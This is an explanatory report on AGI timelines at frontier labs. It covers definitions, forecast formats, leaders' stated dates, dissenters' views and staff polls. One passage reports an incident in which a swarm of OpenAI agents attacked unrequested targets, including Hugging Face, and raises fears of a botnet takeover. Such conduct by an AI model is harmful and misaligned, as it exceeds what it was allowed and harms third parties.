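# AGI timelines inside frontier AI labs: what leaders and staff expect, and how it shapes their work and lives

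## What an AGI timeline is and whose timelines are at issue

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess. An AGI timeline is a person's belief about when AGI, or another stated capability, will arrive. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general models. Several of them have declared AGI their goal, and many people who work there think it is only a few years away. Researchers call this view "short timelines", which in this report means thinking that AGI is likely within about five years.

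A year alone is hard to interpret, because two people who both say 2028 may expect different kinds of AI, and one person can truthfully give several different years without changing their mind.

### What counts as AGI

No definition of AGI is generally accepted, but the most common kind compares machines with people over a wide range of mental work. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of 51 specialists, uses "AGI" for systems that match or exceed human performance across such a range, and describes this wording as vague. The definition leaves open which people the machine must match, and on how many tasks. In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed a scale called the Levels of AGI, which rates systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the scale, a general system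 is "Competent" when it performs like the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" when it outperforms everyone. Systems from about 2024 reached only "Emerging", below all of these. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard and adapts tests from human psychometrics in ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, since superseded, scored 57%.

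OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A model could pass every university exam and still fall short of this definition because it could not do a job unsupervised. The definition doesn't exclude manual work, so a forecaster who counts nursing and bricklaying, which would require capable robots, will give a later date than one who counts only work done at a computer. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't refer to work.

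Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024 that he dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". He defines it as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and he repeated his full definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Powerful AI can use every interface open to a person who works remotely, and it can carry out tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner can run millions of copies, separately or together, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

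That is a far higher bar than the middle of the range of skilled adults, and Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* notes that others might call the same thing AGI or even superintelligence. Founders of the same lab can differ as widely. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition from DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who puts AGI at the point where a machine performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Co-founder Shane Legg uses "minimal AGI" for an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and "full AGI" for one that covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI,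 so the choice of definition alone can move his date by that much.

The philosopher Toby Ord disagrees in *Broad Timelines* (2026) with people who conclude that the word "AGI" is useless. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can plan for the stretch inside the cloud and bring ropes for it, even though they won't be able to name the step at which they enter. He thinks we are already reaching its edge, and he mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that current frontier systems should count as AGI. The concept was more useful for planning from a distance than it is for deciding whether AGI has arrived.

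### Thresholds near AGI

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, a higher standard than AGI, which is measured against human ability. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass any person, however clever, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026).

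An automated researcher is an AI system that can carry out AI research projects with little or no human direction. It need not be able to negotiate a lease or teach a child to read, so it could exist before AGI does. It might set off recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the next AI systems and each round speeds up the one after. Amodei writes that AI already produces much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next generation, and that the current generation may be only one to two years from building the next one by itself. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI expects AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years.

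The stronger people expect this loop to be, the less time they leave between the automated researcher and everything beyond it. In April 2025, Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published that month, gave even odds that an AI would code better than any human by 2030. He put AGI one year later. Someone who expects experiments, chips or data to hold the loop back would add many more years.

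### Forms a forecast can take

Suppose that at the end of 2026 an invented forecaster, Anna, spreads her belief about AGI, on one fixed definition, over the years ahead.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives then | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period | The same, if nothing interrupts progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% | 10% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% | 28% |
| 2029 | 12% | 34% | 43% |
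| 2030 | 9% | 43% | 54% |
| 2031 | 8% | 51% | 64% |
| 2032 | 6% | 57% | 71% |
| 2033–2036 | 11% | 68% | 85% |
| 2037–2046 | 8% | 76% | 95% |
| Later or never | 24% | | |

Her most likely year for AGI, the mode, is 2028, at 14%, but she gives only a 22% chance that AGI will have arrived by the end of that year. Her median date, when the cumulative chance reaches 50%, falls in 2031. If a journalist asks for the probability by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, she answers 43%, and the journalist could fairly report that she doesn't expect AGI by then.

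The last column is a conditional forecast. Anna thinks there is a one-in-five chance that war, regulation or a collapse in funding interrupts progress, and that if this happens, AGI will not come before 2047. All the probability she places on the years up to 2046 therefore comes from cases without an interruption. Dividing those probabilities by 0.8 gives her forecast for a world without interruption, which has a median of 2030. Anna has now given 2028, 2030 and 2031, all based on the same beliefs.

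A forecaster can also give a yearly chance, the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. Anna gives 2029 a 12% chance, and 78% of her probability falls after 2028, so her yearly chance for 2029 is 12/78, or about 15%. Her yearly chance for 2028 is also about 15%. The most likely year comes so early because AGI can first arrive in a later year only if it did not arrive in any earlier one. Someone whose yearly chance stayed at 15% would always name the next year as the most likely, while their median would be the fifth year from now. They could say "quite possibly next year" for a decade without contradicting themselves, though each year without AGI would be some evidence that 15% was too high.

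Confusion between a forecaster's median and most likely year has affected coverage of *AI 2027*. The scenario took its year from the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when he began writing. His median had moved to 2028 by publication, but the team kept 2027 because they saw it as close to the most likely year, as Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Newspapers then reported that the forecast had moved much later. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads, objected that several newspapers had compared an old most likely year with new medians. It also admitted that it had not displayed its old medians prominently. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

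Ord treats Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 as a warning against stating a timeline as a single number. It peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance of AGI by then, and its middle 80% runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Most people who heard "four years" from Kokotajlo would take it to mean three to five. Ord thinks a fair summary would be that Kokotajlo does not know, and that AGI could be next year or six presidential terms away.

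Some AGI forecasts depend on conditions, which are easier to leave out than percentages. Quoting a date without its condition makes the forecast look unconditional. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* records that Alexander Kruel, who interviewed 37 experts in 2011 and 2012, asked each for the years by which human-level AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, "assuming beneficial political and economic development" and no catastrophe that halted progress. Lab leaders sometimes attach a condition too. Amodei writes that AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years if the exponential trend continues, and adds that this is not certain.

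### Where the belief in a datable AGI came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997. Legg arrived at it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), and it became the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had settled on 2028 as his date for AGI more than two decades earlier, when he was a software engineer and had just read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he gave a most likely year of 2025, an average of 2028, and a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. The average was later than the most likely year because of the probability he gave to the 2030s. He argued that the fastest computers were on course for 10^20 operations a second before 2030, so computing power would soon stop being the obstacle, and that neuroscience was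 supplying useful hints about the algorithms. The next year he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Suleyman. In its charter, published in April 2018 (The Next Web, 2018), OpenAI called the timeline to AGI uncertain but committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first. The typical trigger was "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which amounts to a median date less than two years away.

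Apparent agreement about timelines can depend on whom one asks, a problem that readers of Legg's post raised at once and that persists. Carl Shulman doubted in the comments that people with similar knowledge would make similar predictions. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing roughly agreed with him, but he conceded that this was quite likely a selection effect. Shulman offered a counterexample, Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, who had strong expertise in both AI and neuroscience and disagreed sharply.

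### Whose timelines

This report mainly covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Which companies count as AGI labs depends on the definition. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* defined an "AGI lab" as one with the stated goal of building AGI, then added Microsoft and Meta because they did similar research.

Executives such as Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supply most of the public dates. They also raise money, recruit and lobby, so a date from one of them is a company's public position as well as a belief. Research staff train and test the models, and may see results months before outsiders do. Their public remarks often imply a timeline without stating one. CBS News reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the odds that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten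 years at more than one in ten. That estimate implies at least the same odds that AI capable of doing so will exist by then.

Other staff, such as lawyers, recruiters and the people who run the data centres, appear much less in print. The little that outsiders know about them gives reason not to assume that everyone at a lab agrees. In 2023 Legg's internal AGI community at Google DeepMind had around 600 members, about a quarter of all employees. Joining showed an interest in AGI but not a belief in any particular date, and the other three-quarters may have been sceptical, busy or unwilling to join another messaging channel.

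Former staff can speak more freely, but those who do often left in alarm. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". People can also carry their views from one group to the next. Kokotajlo, who led the AI Futures Project after working at OpenAI, already had a median forecast of 2029 when he joined OpenAI in 2022, and by that December it was 2027.

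AI safety nonprofits study the risks of AI but train no frontier models. Many of the timeline figures in the press come from their staff, because they work on the question professionally and publish their estimates in unusual detail. A small survey suggests that safety researchers' views can differ considerably from those of other AI experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed, from 1 to 5, that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Safety researchers averaged 1.86, people in industry 2.93 and academics 3.18. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, and most came through a single fellowship, while "industry" included engineers at any company. The survey therefore provides some evidence about safety researchers but very little about frontier labs.

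News reports present these people together. The CBS News article quotes Coxon, Hubinger and Kokotajlo, but the "AI expert" in its headline is Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT. Although the article gives each person's affiliation, a reader who remembers only the headline may think the claim came from a lab.

Writers on the forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum are even harder to classify, because lab employees, nonprofit researchers, academics and hobbyists all post there. Their forecasts also differ. Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong is 2038, and his middle 80% range runs from three to 100 years away. A commenter on his essay gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated in less than five years.

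## What lab leaders say about when AGI arrives

Most leaders of the frontier labs expect AI to match or pass people at most mental work within about five years. In November 2026, two of them wrote that superintelligence was arriving or had already arrived. Few of them give both a year and a probability for a defined capability. The table lists each leader's recent statement that comes closest to a forecast, with a second for Altman because his latest one is vaguer.

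| Leader | Date said | Capability meant | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | February 2026 | Early versions of superintelligence | A couple of years, so about 2028 | None given |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 1 December 2026 | AI that "totally" changes what people expect of it | End of 2027 | None given |
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | 6 September 2026 | AI that increasingly drives its own development | The next few years | None given |
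| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | February 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Within ten years; perhaps one to two | 90% within ten years; the shorter date is a "hunch" |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI that builds its successor with no human involvement | By 2027; by the end of 2028 | About 30%; about 60% |
| Jared Kaplan, Anthropic | December 2025 | AI that can do most white-collar work | Two to three years, so 2027 or 2028 | None given |
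| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | All the cognitive abilities people have | End of the decade | About 50% |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Minimal AGI | By 2028 | 50% |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | July 2025 | Superintelligence | "In sight" | None given |
| Alexandr Wang, Meta | 22 November 2026 | Superintelligence | "Arriving" | None given |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 22 November 2026 | Superintelligence | Already here | Stated as fact |

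Only Amodei, Clark, Hassabis and Legg give probabilities, and each of the four gives them for a different capability.

### Anthropic

Since at least 2023, Amodei has expected very capable AI within a few years. That August he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years a model might pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Introducing his 2024 interview with Amodei, the journalist Ezra Klein said Amodei expected the AI of science fiction in much less than ten years. Later that year, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. Semafor reported that by January 2026 he thought it could be two years away.

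He bases his forecast on how fast AI has improved. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, he points out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February interview on Dwarkesh Podcast, he said a "country of geniuses" was only a few years off. *Predictions*, an unsigned collection of leaders' remarks from Frontier Voices, gives his estimate as 90% within ten years, with a hunch that it would take one to two. His remaining doubt was partly about shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, and partly about work whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He was much surer about coding, where a test can show at once whether the program runs.

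In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. His other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That would be between March and September 2027, sooner than most dates in the table. His forecast is about damage, though, and an AI system could do that much while still being far worse than people at most jobs.

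In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so he thought studying them to understand the dangers of later ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks current models are worth studying, and that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators in each lab with the same access as employees, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments, including authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first.

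Altman agreed that the labs "need to pace the frontier" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Musk replied only "Dario is right" (Outlook India, *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Hassabis also expressed support, and President Trump refused to back a slowdown.

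At the end of November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI was passing human abilities "in domain after domain" and called for laws that include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic would start on its own by waiting 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to research more capable ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

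Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, which would barely change a forecast stated in years. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two Amodei said he wanted, provided no other research speeds up to fill the gap. Amodei's hunch of one to two years therefore depends on whether governments adopt a policy he now supports.

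Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave his forecast in May 2026, and The Decoder reported it that month. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, he gives a 30% chance by then, 30% during 2028, and 40% later or never. That works out to about a 43% chance in 2028 if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027. In his newsletter, *Import AI 480*, Clark writes that it is quickly becoming unremarkable for computers to extend human knowledge, as it once became unremarkable for them to recognise objects in pictures. On Ezra Klein's show he described a change from the "talkers" of 2023 and 2024 to the "doers" of 2026 and 2027, according to Frontier Voices.

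Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the *Guardian* in December 2025 that AI would be able to do most white-collar work within two to three years. He also expected that between 2027 and 2030 people would have to decide whether to let AI systems train their own successors. Amodei now also presents recursive self-improvement as a choice.

### OpenAI

Altman's dates for superintelligence have moved closer. In May 2023 he wrote with his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever that AI might exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. In September 2024 he thought superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" (3,000 days would have meant the end of 2032). A year later he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that in "another couple of years" AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries that people can't make on their own, and said he would start to call that superintelligence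 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). At a summit in Delhi in February 2026 he said early versions of superintelligence could be a couple of years away.

Altman's remarks on AGI are much harder to use. The journalist Alex Heath reported that at the DealBook Summit in December 2024, Altman guessed AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", with a long stretch between AGI and superintelligence. In The AI Corner's *Sam Altman on Where AI Is Actually Going*, he calls AGI "poorly defined" and describes a fuzzy period in which it has already happened. He then told *Forbes* that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and a few days later explained that he had meant this spiritually. He conceded that getting there would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs, according to TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. Later in February he said AGI felt "pretty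 close at this point", in Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026). Depending on which remark is used, Altman's date for AGI could be 2025, 2026 or some point in the next few years.

In Delhi he said he had moved his timeline because of progress in mathematics. A year earlier, he said, AI did "okay" at high-school maths, and now a model had just solved seven of ten unsolved research problems set by professional mathematicians. VibeCodeHQ's *Sam Altman* quotes him as expecting "a faster takeoff than I originally thought". The figure of seven comes from him, and mathematics suits AI unusually well because a proof is right or wrong and a computer can often check it.

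On 1 December 2026, Altman predicted that progress would accelerate again in 2027 and OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing known in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He was on stage with the head of Amazon's cloud business, which sells OpenAI's models. The day before, he and Brockman had published an essay proposing limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they would rather never build it than lose control of the future. Two years earlier, Altman had told the DealBook audience that the world would mostly carry on as before when AGI arrived.

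Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, avoids dates. In *An Alien Mind* (2026) he recalls a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague saw the first results that made them confident they could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. They stayed at the office trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime. Three years later, "based on internal results", he strongly expects that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Outsiders can't inspect those results. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI has published a claim that its AI agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers work. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, which fits Pachocki's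 "next few years".

That September, some executives claimed that an era of AGI had begun. Pachocki made a narrower claim, writing that machine intelligence was "starting to exceed that of humans in transformative ways", and that AI needs to surpass only enough human abilities, not all of them, to become very useful or very dangerous. On this view, AI could transform or attack the economy before anyone agreed that it was AGI.

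### Google DeepMind

Hassabis said in May 2023 that AGI might be a few years away, perhaps within a decade. In January 2026 he gave about a 50% chance that by the end of the decade AI would have all the cognitive abilities people have. His outer limit moved a few years earlier. Frontier Voices quotes him as saying "maybe within the next five years".

He holds AI to a stricter test than the other leaders do. He proposes training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He thinks models lack three abilities: learning continually after release, planning coherently over years, and performing consistently within a single subject. A model may win gold at a mathematics olympiad and then fail at elementary arithmetic when someone rewords the question. Better results on hard, well-posed problems wouldn't show that a model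 could pass the 1911 test, because Einstein had to find the right question as well as answer it.

Legg has predicted AGI in 2028 since 2009, though he now applies that date to minimal AGI. If he meant a more capable AGI in 2009, his forecast for it has moved later.

### Meta and xAI

Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that Meta wanted to build general intelligence, but gave no date. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence was "in sight" because Meta had begun to see its AI systems slowly improve themselves. That September he said that if superintelligence is possible in three years and Meta has built its data centres on the assumption of five, it will be too late, and that he would rather risk misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars. A company can plan this way even if it thinks the early date has only a modest chance, so Meta's spending doesn't show that Zuckerberg thinks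 three years is likely.

Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI and now runs Meta's AI research, wrote in a 2025 memo that "Superintelligence is coming", according to Storyboard18's *Who is Alexandr Wang?* (2025). In a November 2026 post, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he wrote that it was "arriving". A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, prompted the post. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had found the proof with Claude. Several computer checks have supported it, and Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* cites a report that independent mathematicians think it almost certainly valid.

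Wang argues in *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) that intelligence stopped holding models back in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 began to solve the hardest problems in the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. He reasons that those problems demand more raw intelligence than most professionals ever need at work. Models still lacked knowledge of particular fields, context and practical skill, he says, and two years of work on these gaps produced models that code and use computers well. He argues that because AI research is far less demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis, models will automate it too and improve themselves.

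The weak assumption is that a task people find harder is also harder for a machine. Hassabis's example of an olympiad-winning model that stumbles over arithmetic counts against it. Wang also lists experimentation among the remaining gaps, and AI research consists largely of experiments, which take time and scarce chips however clever the researcher is. The statistician Will Fithian objected in Common Dreams that Wang never offered to slow Meta down. Wang did write that Zuckerberg had asked all labs, Meta included, to spend the vast majority of their computing power on serving customers rather than on self-improvement.

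Musk said in July 2023 that superintelligence was five or six years away. In January 2026 he expected AI to be smarter than any single person by the end of that year or the next. On the day of Wang's post he wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'*. One extraordinary proof doesn't show that AI is superior in every other field, and that same day Wang described what models still lacked.

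### Longer timelines from people who built the field

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Meta in late 2025 after twelve years to found his own company. He has argued for years that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text, will not reach human-level intelligence however large they grow. In September 2026 he still called them "not a viable path" to that goal, the French magazine Alliancy reported.

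Part of LeCun's case compares the data a child takes in through sight with the data a language model is trained on. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10^14 bytes. A large language model gets about as much data from nearly all the public text on the internet, which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read. The child learns from this visual data how objects behave, such as that a cup falls when pushed off a table, and LeCun thinks text leaves most of this out. He wants systems that have lasting memory, learn a model of the world from video and other sensory data, predict the consequences of their actions in abstract terms rather than pixel by pixel, and use those predictions to plan. In 2024 he thought it would take years, if not a decade, to get all this working.

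He also argues that errors accumulate. If each new word has a one in 1,000 chance of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, a 1,000-word answer stays on course only about 37% of the time. The calculation assumes that a model can't notice a mistake and go back. Reasoning models often do, and the long computer-checked proofs of 2026 are hard to explain if errors accumulate at that rate. The argument about the physical world has held up better, since these proofs don't test it.

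Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led the computer vision team for Tesla's self-driving software, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought the remaining problems were solvable but hard, and based his estimate on about fifteen years of watching how long such problems take. He said an AI worker that a company could employ like a person would need to learn continually, use a computer well, and handle images and sound as easily as text, which current agents couldn't do.

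His experience at Tesla suggested that the last part takes longest, because a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first "nine" of reliability. He found that each further nine, from 90% to 99% and from 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. He also criticised reinforcement learning, the method used to train reasoning models. A model tries a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. If the model makes several mistakes before it reaches the right answer, the training strengthens those mistakes too, so the model learns very little from each long attempt.

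Karpathy doubted that AI would soon speed up AI research, because coding models had been little help when he wrote an unusual program. This argument has since weakened. In January 2026 he wrote that within weeks he had gone from writing most of his code himself to leaving about 80% of it to agents. His point about reliability is unaffected, because he still had to watch what the agents did.

Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and now runs Safe Superintelligence, did as much as anyone to show that larger models trained on more data perform better. In November 2025 he said the age of scaling was over, and he estimated that it would take five to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman. He says models generalise much worse than people do. According to Frontier Voices, he compares them to a student who has memorised 10,000 competitive programming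 problems and still can't design real software. He suspects that researchers cause part of the problem by choosing training tasks that resemble the tests they want a model to pass.

Sutskever thinks people have a value function that models lack, meaning a sense of whether a course of action is going well before the outcome is known. Standard reinforcement learning, by contrast, often gives a model feedback only at the end of a task. He suggests that emotions may provide this sense in people, citing a stroke patient who lost his emotional responses but kept his IQ, and who could then barely make trivial decisions. He thinks a digital computer could do everything the brain does, because he regards the brain as a biological computer. He expects the missing idea to come from research rather than from larger data centres, but doesn't claim to know when.

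### The same forecasts on a common definition

Frontier Voices describes the leaders of three labs as having converged on AGI between 2027 and 2035, with Hassabis slightly more cautious than the others. Some of that pattern disappears when the forecasts refer to the same capability. Hassabis's standard is close to what Legg calls full AGI, which Legg expects three to six years after minimal AGI, or roughly 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI comes in 2028. So although Legg sounds bolder, he puts full AGI later than Hassabis, who gives it even odds by 2030. Amodei's powerful AI is also a high bar, and his hunch is that it will arrive in 2027 or 2028. All three appear to say "about 2028 or 2030", but their forecasts for comparable systems differ by up to seven years.

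Lab leaders agree more closely on when AI will be able to do AI research than on when AGI will arrive. Clark thinks the chance that AI can do this research passes 50% during 2028. Amodei thought in January 2026 that AI might build its next generation by itself within one to two years. Pachocki expects AI to increasingly drive its own development in the next few years.

The dissenters are closer to the leaders than headlines suggest. Sutskever's range begins in 2030, the year by which Hassabis gives AGI even odds. Karpathy's central estimate is about 2035, and Amodei gives 90% odds that AGI will arrive by about then. If Karpathy is right, Amodei's 90% was much too high, but AGI arriving in 2033 would be consistent with both forecasts.

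Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether AI must learn on the job as people do. Altman grants that today's models can't notice something they can't do and learn it by the next day, yet he is willing to say that AGI has arrived. Hassabis sees the same limitation and says it hasn't, so the two disagree largely about what "AGI" means. Amodei makes a factual claim instead, telling Patel that broad training, together with the ability to consider very large amounts of material at once, may be enough without any new way of learning. If so, the trends he relies on can be used to estimate when powerful AI will arrive. Sutskever thinks powerful AI will take an idea that nobody has had yet, and past growth in computing power gives little indication of when someone will have it.

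## What is known about the expectations of ordinary lab staff

Outsiders know far less about what the tens of thousands of employees at these companies expect than about what the ten leaders in the table above expect. The evidence on employees comes from staff polls, interviews, a petition and social media posts. Only the polls asked for a predicted date, and none of the evidence comes from a random sample of a frontier lab's staff.

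### Staff polls

Hao (2020) reported in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* that OpenAI's employees used to vote every year on when AGI would arrive. They mostly treated the vote as a fun way to bond, and their estimates differed widely, but half the lab bet that AGI was likely within 15 years, or by about 2035. Hao had spent three days at the company's office, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020).

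If "likely" meant more likely than not, the typical employee in 2020 had a median date for AGI of about 2035. That median corresponds to a constant yearly chance of about 4.5%, while a median five years away corresponds to about 13%. At least half the staff of a company whose stated goal was AGI therefore did not have short timelines, and many of the others may not have either.

Hao's sentence about the result doesn't give the number of voters or define AGI, and people may guess more boldly in a game than in answer to a serious question. Unlike a petition, the vote was easy to take part in for employees who found the subject dull or silly. But the vote is old, and most current OpenAI employees joined after 2020, at a company that already had a famous product, so their views may differ from those of the early staff in either direction.

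Conjecture (2023) published a more careful poll of its own employees. It is a small AI safety startup in London, not a frontier lab. In April 2023, 23 people from across its teams answered questions about AGI and human extinction. Eighteen of them forecast when AGI would arrive, using the definition on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and giving a probability distribution instead of a single year. The other five gave no date, one of them because they rejected the premise of the question.

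The most common median dates were 2030 and 2035, and all 18 fell from 2027 to 2035. Respondents also gave a year by which they thought AGI was 75% likely to have arrived. The middle answer was 2039, but answers ranged from 2029 to 2300. Most people's median was seven or more years away, even at a company that worked full time on the dangers of AGI.

The Metaculus community's median was 2031 at the time. Maris Sala, who ran the survey, thought respondents had probably anchored on it, so the agreement between their dates and the public forecasters' is weak evidence that either group was right. Conjecture's staff had also chosen to work on AI safety at a company whose founder expected AGI soon, and someone who expected it in 2070 would have had less reason to apply. Similar answers from staff at a large lab with a mix of products would be much more informative.

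The same 23 people gave a median probability of 70% that humans would fail to control advanced AI and that this would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Nobody said less than 10%. Their dates for AGI were still close to those of Metaculus users, though anchoring may have hidden a difference.

### Interviews with lab researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven were researchers at frontier labs, four had been, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, which milestones would show this happening, and what risks it carried. They also asked about an intelligence explosion, meaning recursive self-improvement that no longer needs people.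 None of the 14 core questions was about when AGI would arrive.

The question closest to timelines was whether there is already a clear path to AI that automates AI research. Most of the current lab researchers thought so and expected steady improvement of existing methods to be enough. The academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. Former lab researchers had mixed views.

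For planning purposes, one lab researcher assumed that the length of software task AI can complete half the time would keep doubling about every four months, a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. On that assumption, the researcher said, "you can put it on a calendar". The researcher thought it might take five more doublings to reach 40 hours, about a working week. At four months each, those doublings would take 20 months, which leads to April or May 2027. A system that completes week-long coding tasks half the time could still fall well short of AGI.

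Other lab researchers sounded calmer. One criticised the idea that self-improvement doesn't exist today and will start once somebody gets it working, and expected a much more gradual process. Another said that AI might soon automate AI research, but that this might be "not that big of a deal". Someone with that view could truthfully report a very short timeline for automated research while expecting ordinary life to go on much as before.

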